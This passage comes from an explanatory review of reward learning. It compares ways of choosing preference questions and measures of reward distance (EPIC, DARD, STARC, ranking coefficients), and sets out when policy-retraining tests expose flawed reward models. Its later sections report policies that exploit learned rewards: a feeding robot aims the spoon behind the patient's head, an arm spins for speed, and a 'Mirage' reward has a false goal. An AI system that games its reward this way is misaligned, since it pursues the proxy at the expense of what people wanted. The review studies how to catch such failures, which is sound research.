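The difference was largest in the building, where the robot had to learn 19 weights, one for travel time and one for each of 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid. After ten questions, both methods had equally poor estimates of the weights. But after five questions, the regret method had already found the user's best path in nearly every trial, while information gain was still far from it in some trials. It isn't surprising that the regret method found the best path without good estimates of the weights. Each start and goal had between 5 and 32 sampled best paths, and five error-free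 answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities. Estimating 19 continuous weights would take many more answers.

In the four-feature driving problem, regret and information gain ended with about the same path error, although information gain had learned more accurate weights. In the version with more features, regret had lower path error. Its questions were also easier in both versions, since two paths with very different consequences are easy to tell apart. All the users were simulated, and in the four-feature problem they had a 94% chance of giving the answer that matched the true weights when asked regret's questions, against 84% with information gain's.

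Choosing questions by regret requires the program to find the best path for every weight vector it considers, and limits it to asking people to compare complete paths. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) removes the second restriction. Among the policies that might be best, its method finds the two whose difference in reward is most uncertain, then asks the question it expects to reveal most about that difference. In the paper's example, a robot collecting food has two routes that might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

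The method was tested on a simulated swimming robot that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, policies trained on the reward it learned had an average regret of 2.4. Choosing questions for information gain about the reward gave a regret of 13.3, slightly worse than the 11.8 from choosing them at random. The method had lower regret because it learned about the parts of the corridor where its policies were likely to go, even though its learned weights weren't necessarily closer to the true ones.

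The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. In the driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues found only a small difference between their method and information gain. With neural-network rewards on standard robot tasks, their method did better on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few environments. It also took about 40 hours on the swimming task, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. They acknowledge that a method built to find a good policy in one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in others.

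*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when targeting behaviour instead of the reward itself is worth the extra effort. Doing so helps most when much of the reward has no bearing on what the robot will do. The paper's methods learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and choose the situations in which to ask an expert what to do. In a 10 × 10 grid where the robot always started from one of two squares, a method that focused on regret in the squares the robot would actually visit reached zero regret within 50 demonstrated actions. Methods that targeted the reward did worse, as did a regret method that treated all squares equally. In an 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, learning about the reward and learning about regret worked equally well.

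Bajgar and colleagues also prove that their basic regret method eventually produces a policy whose regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, even if the expert makes mistakes. A reward learner could use that condition to decide when to stop asking questions. Weight alignment can't provide such a stopping rule outside a simulation. The proof is little help in planning a study, though, because their formula allows for more than a trillion demonstrations on the larger grid, assuming four actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

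### Learning the reward up to the differences that matter

Finding one good policy is too narrow a goal when the reward will be used somewhere new. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose what two rewards must agree on, such as which choices they predict or how they rank a set of trajectories. For each possible question, the program updates its belief under each answer and calculates how well pairs of rewards drawn from that belief would agree. It then asks the question with the highest expected agreement. Once all the plausible rewards agree on the chosen measure, further questions are pointless, even if the weights are still uncertain.

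The designer can calculate this agreement on trajectories from the place where the reward will be used, while the person compares trajectories from somewhere safer or cheaper. It also avoids having to find the best trajectory for every candidate reward, as the regret method must. Ellis and colleagues compared their approach with information gain in three settings:

| Setting | Where the questions came from | Where the reward had to work |
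|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Trajectories with 15 normally distributed features | Trajectories in which 10 features were always close to 1 or −1 |
| Feeding a patient | A simulated Sawyer robot arm | A simulated Jaco robot arm |
| Writing quality | Reddit comments on veterinary questions | Reddit comments on philosophy |

Their approach learned rewards that agreed better with the true reward in all three. The version designed for a given measure didn't always do best on it. On the Reddit task, questions chosen to improve predicted choices eventually gave better results on the ranking measure than questions chosen for that measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions were chosen one at a time, without planning ahead.

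Ellis and colleagues' program had trajectories or comments from the new setting that the information-gain program didn't use, so some of the improvement may come from that extra knowledge. The Reddit comments were real, but the preferences came from 50 random weightings of features such as readability and sentiment. In all three settings, Ellis and colleagues measured agreement between rewards without optimising a policy on any of them. Their results support learning only what matters for predictions and rankings in the new setting, but don't show whether the robot arm would then feed the patient better.

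Later work has taken up the idea only in part. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information gain of new feedback relative to a specified target, rather than using one measure for every purpose, and chooses the feedback with the largest worst-case gain. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and CRED, the method from Tung and colleagues, still select questions by information gain about the weights. Tung and colleagues mention maximum regret as an alternative but prefer information gain because it directly measures how much uncertainty about the weights a question should remove.

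CRED addresses the transfer problem by changing the environment between questions, but Tung and colleagues score the result by the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. On a full grid, where every feature varies independently, this correlation equals weight alignment after each weight is multiplied by the spread of its feature. Like alignment, it therefore doesn't account for which paths are possible or which one the planner would choose.

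In the study with 25 people, the median correlation after six questions was 0.97 for a robot carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.78 for a delivery robot meant to avoid crossing asphalt. How much asphalt a robot with a correlation of 0.78 would cross depends on the streets available. The software already computed the best route for any set of weights, so the study could have measured regret on a few new maps with little extra work.

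## Can two reward functions be compared in a way that predicts behaviour?

Weight alignment can't compare two neural-network rewards, so researchers have to compare the scores the rewards assign. The simplest method is to score a sample of transitions (each a state, an action and the next state) with both rewards and measure how far apart the scores are.

This raw distance can be a very poor guide to behaviour. Doubling all of a reward's scores can move it far from the original without changing any decision. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward whose scores are all tiny is very close to the same reward with every sign reversed, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

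### Potential shaping

Rescaling is easy to correct for. A harder case is potential shaping, which can make a reward look completely different without changing the best policy. It gives each state a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for every transition:

new reward = old reward + γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, A and B, and γ is 0.9. The original reward is always zero, and the potential is 0 in A and 10 in B.

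| Move | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|
| A to A | 0 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| B to A | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The robot gains nothing overall by entering B, even though that move earns it 9. If it starts in A, enters B and comes straight back, it earns 9 and then −10, which is discounted to −9. If it stays in B forever, it earns 9 and then −1 at every later step, and those losses also add up to −9 after discounting. Every policy earns a discounted total of 0 from A and −10 from B, so shaping gives the robot no reason to prefer one policy to another. The same is true when the original reward isn't zero, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total from a given starting state.

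Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the set of best policies, and that any other addition to the reward changes that set for some reward and some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. For example, with γ at 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward.

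Engineers often shape rewards deliberately to give a learning robot more frequent feedback. A reward learned from comparisons can also be shaped by accident, since shaping doesn't change the ranking of long trajectories that start in the same state. A measure that counted shaping as an error could reject a good reward.

### Building the EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to give equivalent rewards a distance of zero. It begins with canonicalisation, which turns a reward and all its shaped versions into the same standard reward. For a transition from state s to state s′ by action a, the standard reward is

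C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (overall average reward)

The averages use actions and next states drawn at random. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward of every transition out of s and the average for leaving s by 1, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms cancel changes in the potential of s′ and constants added to the reward.

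In the two-room example, if the next room is equally likely to be A or B, the average reward is 4.5 for leaving A and −5.5 for leaving B, and the overall average is −0.5. The standard reward for going from A to B is therefore

9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0

The other three moves also come out at zero, which was the reward before shaping.

EPIC then takes the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

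Pearson distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The distance rises quickly as the correlation falls from 1, so a correlation of 0.9 already gives a distance of 0.22. Multiplying all of a function's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrate the result with four rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so their EPIC distance is 0 even though they look quite different. Path and Cliff have a distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If the robot always moves in the chosen direction, the same policy is best for both. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff follows the top row instead of the middle one, incurring a penalty of 1 to avoid the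 risk of falling into squares with a penalty of 4.

Training policies on a grid without slipping would therefore not have distinguished Path from Cliff. Whether the distance of 0.27 is a useful warning depends on where the robot will work. EPIC leaves out the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action, so its distance includes differences that matter only under some dynamics.

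### What the regret bound is worth

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the behaviour of the best policy for each of the two rewards. At any time step, neither policy may make a transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the coverage distribution.

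Suppose K is 10, the true reward has size 1, γ is 0.99 and the EPIC distance is 0.05. The bound is then 16 × 10 × 1 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 800. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, discounted totals lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below 0.0125, which requires a correlation above 0.9997. A K of 10 may also be too low. For a coverage distribution that treats all transitions alike, K is guaranteed only to be at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 324 for nine states and four actions.

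So the bound doesn't help decide whether a reward with a distance of 0.05 is good enough. It shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in untested environments, as long as the coverage distribution includes what the best policies do there. Weight alignment gives a similar result for linear rewards with bounded features, but EPIC's result also covers neural networks.

A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee any regret. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is random whatever the robot does. If the reward depends only on the state, all policies earn the same on average, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret. No measure that ignores the environment can avoid this problem.

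### A maze and a false goal

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether EPIC predicts the results of training. They used PointMaze, where a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on numerical reward labels, one from preference comparisons, and two by adversarial imitation, a method that trains a reward and a policy together. All the data came from the true reward. They then trained new policies on each learned reward and measured the policies' return under the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

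They added a reward called Mirage, designed to defeat these measures. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The distances below use transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
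|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the separation holds in the new maze. (The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did well in the original maze, and only the policies trained from scratch failed.) But EPIC doesn't order the good rewards correctly. In the new maze, policies trained on the preference reward did best and those trained on the true reward did worst of the three, the reverse of the order their EPIC distances suggest. These differences are small,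 and some probably come from the training algorithm.

Mirage goes undetected when the coverage distribution hardly includes the false goal, which is on the far side of the wall. A random policy rarely gets there, and the expert has no incentive to. On transitions from either policy, Mirage and the true reward give almost the same scores. Under random coverage, Mirage even looks closer to the true reward than either good learned reward does. Mixing the two policies reveals the problem because the expert often takes the point around the wall and the random actions then lead it away from the true goal.

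This doesn't contradict the regret bound. A policy trained on Mirage makes transitions that are almost absent from the random or expert data, so K is so large that the bound allows almost any loss. But nobody can calculate K without knowing where the optimised policy will go. Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but they knew where they had put the false goal. A researcher with a learned reward doesn't know whether it has a false goal, and training a policy is one way to find out.

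### Scoring moves that can't happen

EPIC's canonicalisation uses the average reward for moving from a state to randomly drawn states, and most of those moves may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data for a learned reward contain no such moves, so the scores it gives them are likely to be arbitrary. EPIC includes these scores in its averages, which distorts the standardised rewards of ordinary moves.

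Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. For a move from s to s′, it averages the rewards of moves that the robot could make from s and from s′. The last term in the formula still averages over moves from a neighbour of s to a neighbour of s′. Some of these may be impossible, but they are much closer to real moves than teleporting is. Potential shaping still doesn't affect the result, and the final step is the same Pearson distance.

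Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must touch a target. One hand-made reward gave possible moves a shaped version of the true reward and gave impossible moves random noise. The distances below use transitions from random actions.

| Environment | Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return after training |
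|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The noise gives the reward a large EPIC distance, even though it can't affect a policy, which never makes an impossible move. In Reacher, EPIC also wrongly places the preference reward closer to the true reward than the other learned reward, although its policy earned less than half as much as the other's. DARD orders the two correctly in both environments, and its distances changed very little when a learned model of the environment replaced the exact one.

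DARD distances are still hard to interpret on their own. In Reacher, the regression reward trains a good policy, yet its distance is only 0.014 from that of a reward that trains a poor one. The
poor reward's distance is 0.064, while the regression reward's distance rises to 0.184 when it is measured on transitions from an expert. DARD can rank rewards on the same transitions, but these results don't support a general threshold for a good reward.

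The experiment also shows a limit of treating shaped rewards as identical. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6, while policies trained on a shaped version of it earned 12.0. The two rewards differ only by shaping, so every distance in this section that removes shaping gives a distance of zero between them. They also have the same best policy, but the training algorithm didn't find it, and got closer with the shaped reward. These distances therefore can't predict which of two equivalent rewards will be easier to learn from.

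Unlike EPIC, DARD does not cover changes in the environment, since it assumes the robot will work under roughly the dynamics in the model. It is also unreliable when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, where each step is short and the reward changes smoothly with distance from the goal. They give no regret bound for DARD.

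### An upper and a lower bound

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's bound measures regret on the wrong scale. A loss of 1 point is trivial if the best and worst policies are 100 points apart, but it is the largest possible loss if they are 1 point apart. EPIC's bound scales with the size of the reward function's scores, which can be large even when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny.

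EPIC can rate two rewards as nearly identical when they lead to opposite behaviour, because its distance can depend mostly on impossible moves. Suppose both rewards give 100 for walking through a wall, and have exactly opposite scores, between −1 and 1, for everything the robot can do. If the coverage distribution includes walking through walls, those moves dominate the correlation and the EPIC distance is close to zero, even though the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC distance doesn't give an upper bound on regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, in any environment.

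STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics apply to a particular environment. They are unaffected by rescaling, shaping, or how a reward is divided among chance outcomes. For example, if an action leads to one of two squares with equal probability, a reward of 0 in one and 10 in the other is the same, on average, as a reward of 5 in both. EPIC and DARD don't remove this difference. In a fixed environment, these three kinds of change, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the order of all policies.

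A STARC metric can be calculated in several ways. The most practical starts with any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and works out V(s), the discounted reward the policy can expect from each state. It then replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with

average over next states of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)] − V(s)

This is the advantage of taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. In the two-room example, V is 0 in A and −10 in B, so going from A to B gets 9 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = 0, as it should. The calculation then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

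Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for every STARC metric. Take any two policies, and suppose the learned reward puts the second at least level with the first. Switching from the first to the second then has a limited cost:

loss of true reward ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

There is also always some pair of policies for which the switch costs at least

L × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

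U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of the metric, but not on the two rewards. The upper bound means a small distance rules out a large loss, and the lower bound means a large distance always reflects a possible loss. A distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other measure with both bounds can differ from a STARC metric only by constant factors.

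The lower bound is possible because the metric takes the environment into account. In an environment where no action makes a difference, the STARC distance between any two rewards is zero. The upper bound applies to any change of policy that doesn't lower the learned reward, even if the new policy isn't the best one. This suits real training, which usually stops before it finds the best policy.

The size of U still matters. Suppose the metric scales rewards so that the best and worst policies are 1 apart, and defines distance as the largest difference between the two standardised rewards. The proof then gives a U of 2 / (1 − γ), or 200 when γ is 0.99, so the distance must be below 0.005 before the bound rules out losing the whole gap between the best and worst policies. This is less strict than it sounds, because the scaling makes the rewards themselves small, and 0.01 per step can add up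 to that gap. But as with EPIC, the bound may still be too loose to be useful in practice.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different measures of reward distance predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated the regret between the best policies for each pair and correlated it with the distance each measure gave. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. A STARC metric with the same type of normalisation and distance had a correlation of 0.856, which rose to 0.873 when they changed those two choices. The choices mattered far more with EPIC's canonicalisation, where one poor combination lowered the correlation to 0.052.

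All three measures therefore predict regret fairly well, STARC best of all, but the experiment is weak evidence about learned rewards. It used random rewards, which are no less accurate on impossible moves than on possible ones, so it can't show the fault that DARD was designed to fix. Random rewards also differ from the ones a developer usually has to choose between, which are all fairly close to the truth.

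Large environments add another difficulty, because a STARC metric has to be estimated from samples there. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, comparing the true reward with four others using a version of the metric that ranges from 0 to 2.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
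| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is what one would expect, but the first distance should be zero. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate is too high because the calculation adds absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. They don't consider this a serious problem for ranking rewards, but it is one for deciding whether a reward is safe to use, because even a perfect reward could get an estimate of 0.9. A study could at least include a shaped copy of the true reward, as this one did, to show what a perfect reward would score. The two bounds assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't formally cover Reacher.

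### Measures that need only a ranking

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a true reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial workarounds. A benchmark's creators could fit one careful proxy to the true reward and compare everything else with the proxy. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the learned reward can't be more than 0.15 from the true reward. Where no true reward is available, researchers could compare many learned rewards and put more trust in the largest cluster. But rewards learned from the same people's answers may share mistakes, so if everyone judged a robotic hand from a misleading camera angle, the rewards would agree and all be wrong.

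The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the rank correlation used to evaluate EARS, needs only a ranking of trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it for engineers who choose a reward on behalf of someone who knows the task but not reinforcement learning. It compares that person's ranking with the reward's:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

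P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a car earns a reward of 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is a driver who drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10%, for an average reward of 4. The reward function ranks this driver above the parked car, but most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

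A learned reward with this same 0.67 could be harmless or useless. If its only mistake were ranking a certain crash above a 10% risk of one, the best policy under it would still be to drive safely. If its only mistake were ranking parking above driving safely, the best policy under it would be to never leave the parking space.

Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. Otherwise it can, because shaping adds a different amount for each starting state (0 for A and −10 for B in the two-room example). Gleave and colleagues found the same problem when they correlated the returns of whole episodes. In a simple task with random starting positions, two equivalent rewards had a distance of 0.56.

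Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world in which an agent must eat to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions. To find out which choices were right, the researchers trained agents on every reward function, using three learning algorithms with a range of settings.

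When participants saw only the reward functions and the ranking, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adding each reward's coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 95%. Participants also found the task less demanding with the coefficient. Since they could simply pick the reward with the higher coefficient, the 93% is good evidence that the coefficient predicted the results of training for these pairs.

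But the "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's own evaluation measure, the number of steps without hunger, which also scored the trained agents. The ranking therefore had no human mistakes. A person's ranking would probably be less accurate and would take time that the study didn't count. Twelve trajectories were enough in this small world, giving coefficients close to those from 1,200, but a more complicated task may need more.

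Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a method that also does without the human ranking. To compute their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, they generate a sequence of policies, each supposed to be better than the last, and measure how well the candidate reward agrees with that order. They claim that the method needs neither reinforcement learning nor a true reward.

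Even if the second part of that claim is true, the method must use some information about what people want. Suppose one user wants a robot to clear cups from a table and another wants it to leave them there. A method that used only the environment and the candidate reward would rank policies the same way for both users, and would be wrong for at least one. If it ranked policies by the candidate reward, every reward would pass, because it would agree with its own ranking. The information about which policy is better has to come from elsewhere, such as demonstrations, human judgments or an assumption about what good behaviour looks like. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for not making detailed use of available supervision, which suggests that theirs uses some supervision.

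The claim to avoid reinforcement learning is easier to accept, because someone who already has a good policy can produce worse ones without training by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones. Wang and colleagues report that the policies in their sequences improved steadily in a gridworld and in continuous control, and that their coefficient evaluated rewards better than existing measures. But even a correctly ordered sequence covers only the behaviour of the policies in it. A reward could agree with the whole order and still have a false goal that none of those policies reaches, as Mirage did under expert coverage.

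| Measure | What it needs | What it ignores | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | True reward; sample of transitions | Nothing, including changes that can't affect behaviour | Nothing about the order of policies |
| EPIC | True reward or a close proxy; coverage distribution | Scale, shaping and the environment's dynamics | An upper bound on the regret of the best policy, often too loose to use |
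| DARD | True reward; coverage distribution; model of the environment | Scale and shaping | No proven regret bound |
| STARC | True reward; ability to sample the environment | Scale, shaping and the division of reward among chance outcomes | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret in one finite environment |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Ranking of trajectories | Scale, shaping if starting states match, and the size of each mistake | No regret bound |
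| Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient | Policies in a known order, and so some information about what people want | Behaviour outside the ranked policies | Claimed steady improvement along the sequence, but no limit on regret elsewhere |

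## What does training a policy reveal about a reward model, and what does it hide?

Mirage, the maze reward with a false goal, looked almost perfect when tested on an expert's transitions, but policies trained on it did very badly. Training exposed the fault because it searches for any behaviour the reward scores highly, including behaviour missing from the test set.

In a policy-training test, the researcher freezes the reward model, picks a learning algorithm and several random seeds, and trains one policy per seed. The seeds set the starting weights and the chance events in each run. The researcher then scores the policies with the true reward or, where there isn't one, asks people to judge them. Recording the learned reward too is useful, because a bad policy with a high learned reward has a different cause from a bad policy with a low one.

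### A sound reward can fail and a wrong one can pass

Gleave and colleagues describe two ways this test can mislead. One is a false negative, in which the reward matches what the user wants but the algorithm fails to optimise it. For example, a reward of 1 for putting a cup on a shelf and 0 for everything else may be exactly right, but a robot that starts with random movements may never get the cup onto the shelf, and so never learn what earns the reward. The choice of algorithm can decide the result. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the poor transfer of some learned rewards to the training algorithm, and recommends one kind of algorithm for learning the reward and another for training a policy on it in a new environment.

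In a false positive, a wrong reward produces the right behaviour. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the reward model correctly ranks A first but puts C above B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants. Training with more seeds won't reveal the mistake, because every successful run ends at A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. A weak algorithm can also cause a false positive if it fails to find bad behaviour that a stronger one would find.

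False negatives are easier to detect. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained one policy on the learned reward and a control policy on the true reward, then scored both with the learned reward. Suppose the control policy is better under the true reward. If it gets the lower learned reward, the learned reward is at fault, because it ranks a worse policy above a better one. If it gets the higher learned reward, the algorithm has missed a policy it should have found, so the test hasn't shown that the reward is wrong. The reward could still be wrong, since a better algorithm might find a policy that scores even higher but is worse under the true reward. When there is no true reward, a good demonstration could replace the control policy.

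### Rewards that work for only one policy

Many methods train a policy while they are still learning the reward, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, and researchers often judge the reward by that policy. In a retraining test, they instead freeze the finished reward and train a new policy on it from scratch.

The policy trained alongside a learned reward can do well even when new policies trained on that reward do badly, as happened with the adversarial rewards in PointMaze. With the state-only reward, the original policy earned −5.4, nearly as much as policies trained on the true reward, while new policies in the same maze averaged −27.3 over nine seeds. For the reward that also depended on the action, the figures were −5.05 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policy made but not on those a new policy makes while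 it learns.

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to a shortcut in how modern methods learn rewards from demonstrations. These methods alternate between adjusting the reward, so that it separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and improving the policy on the new reward. Older methods trained the policy to completion each time, so they were already testing whether the reward could train a good policy. Newer ones save time by making only a few policy updates per round. Each version of the reward then has to correct only the current policy's mistakes, so the last version may no longer penalise mistakes the policy stopped making long ago.

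Sapora and colleagues found that such rewards consistently failed to train optimal agents from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. Retraining worked better when they averaged several reward models, sometimes reset the policy to random during reward learning, and used a more stable loss. They also searched for a potential-shaping term that makes retraining faster. Since shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, adding this term should reduce false negatives without hiding a wrong reward.

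Someone who needs one policy for one environment can keep the original policy and discard the reward. Retraining matters to anyone who wants to use the reward with a better algorithm, a different robot or a new environment.

### Why retraining fails

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where training a new policy on a reward learned from comparisons fails, and tried to find the causes. The 2018 Atari paper had already frozen its rewards and trained new policies on them, but it gave the results only half a page.

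Their main task was HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for effort. The researchers used the true reward to generate 2,000 preferences over 50 rounds. Between rounds, they trained the original policy on the latest reward model and collected new clips from it. They varied the length of this training, for example from 1 million total steps (20,000 per round) to 8 million (160,000 per round), but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each total, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each model.

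With more training, the original policies did better but the new ones did worse. A researcher who looked only at the original policies would have chosen the settings that produced the worst rewards for retraining.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of clips used to train the reward model. In an example from the 8-million-step runs, nearly all the clips showed good running, while clips from a 1-million-step run ranged from bad to good. A new policy starts out moving badly, and a reward model trained on few clips of bad or middling movement gives it poor guidance on how to improve. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and the experiment changed the mix of clips only by changing the training time. If they are right, the best policy for some of these rewards might be good but too hard to reach from a random start. Comparing the old and new policies' learned rewards,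 as Tien and colleagues did with their control policy, would help show whether this happened.

A second task rules out the training algorithm as a cause. It was a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms, with a narrow gap between them and reward for staying in the inside room. Here the researchers solved directly for a near-optimal policy under each learned reward, so any failure had to come from the reward. With a single neural network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. (For HalfCheetah, the paper gives average learning curves, not a rate of failure.)

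The original policies rarely visited the outside room, so the networks had little data there and mistakenly gave some squares high scores. A new policy optimised on such a reward may head for one. Averaging the networks' scores helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes. If one network in five gives a square a spurious bonus of 10 and the others give it none, the average bonus is 2, which may be too small to attract the policy.

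In a third task, a simpler 10 × 10 grid, longer training did not harm the new policies, although the rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. Retraining can also succeed in larger tasks, as it did with the preference reward in PointMaze.

### Accurate on pairs, bad to optimise

Tien and colleagues finished learning the reward before training any policy. They produced trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, then used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of them. They fitted a neural network to the labels and trained policies on the network's reward for a million steps, with three seeds. The tasks were to touch a target with a simulated arm (Reacher), feed a patient with a spoon, and scratch an itch on a patient's arm.

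| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | 96.6% | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
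| Itch scratching | 92.8% | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the reward model gives the worse policy a higher reward than the better one, so these aren't false negatives.

The feeding robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller difference in position between spoon and mouth meant better feeding, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference rather than a smaller distance. If 10 centimetres in front of the mouth counts as 10, the mouth itself is 0 and a point 10 centimetres behind it is −10, which gets the highest reward of the three.

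In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning produced speeds far outside the range of that data, so even with a small weight, it earned more reward than reaching the target.

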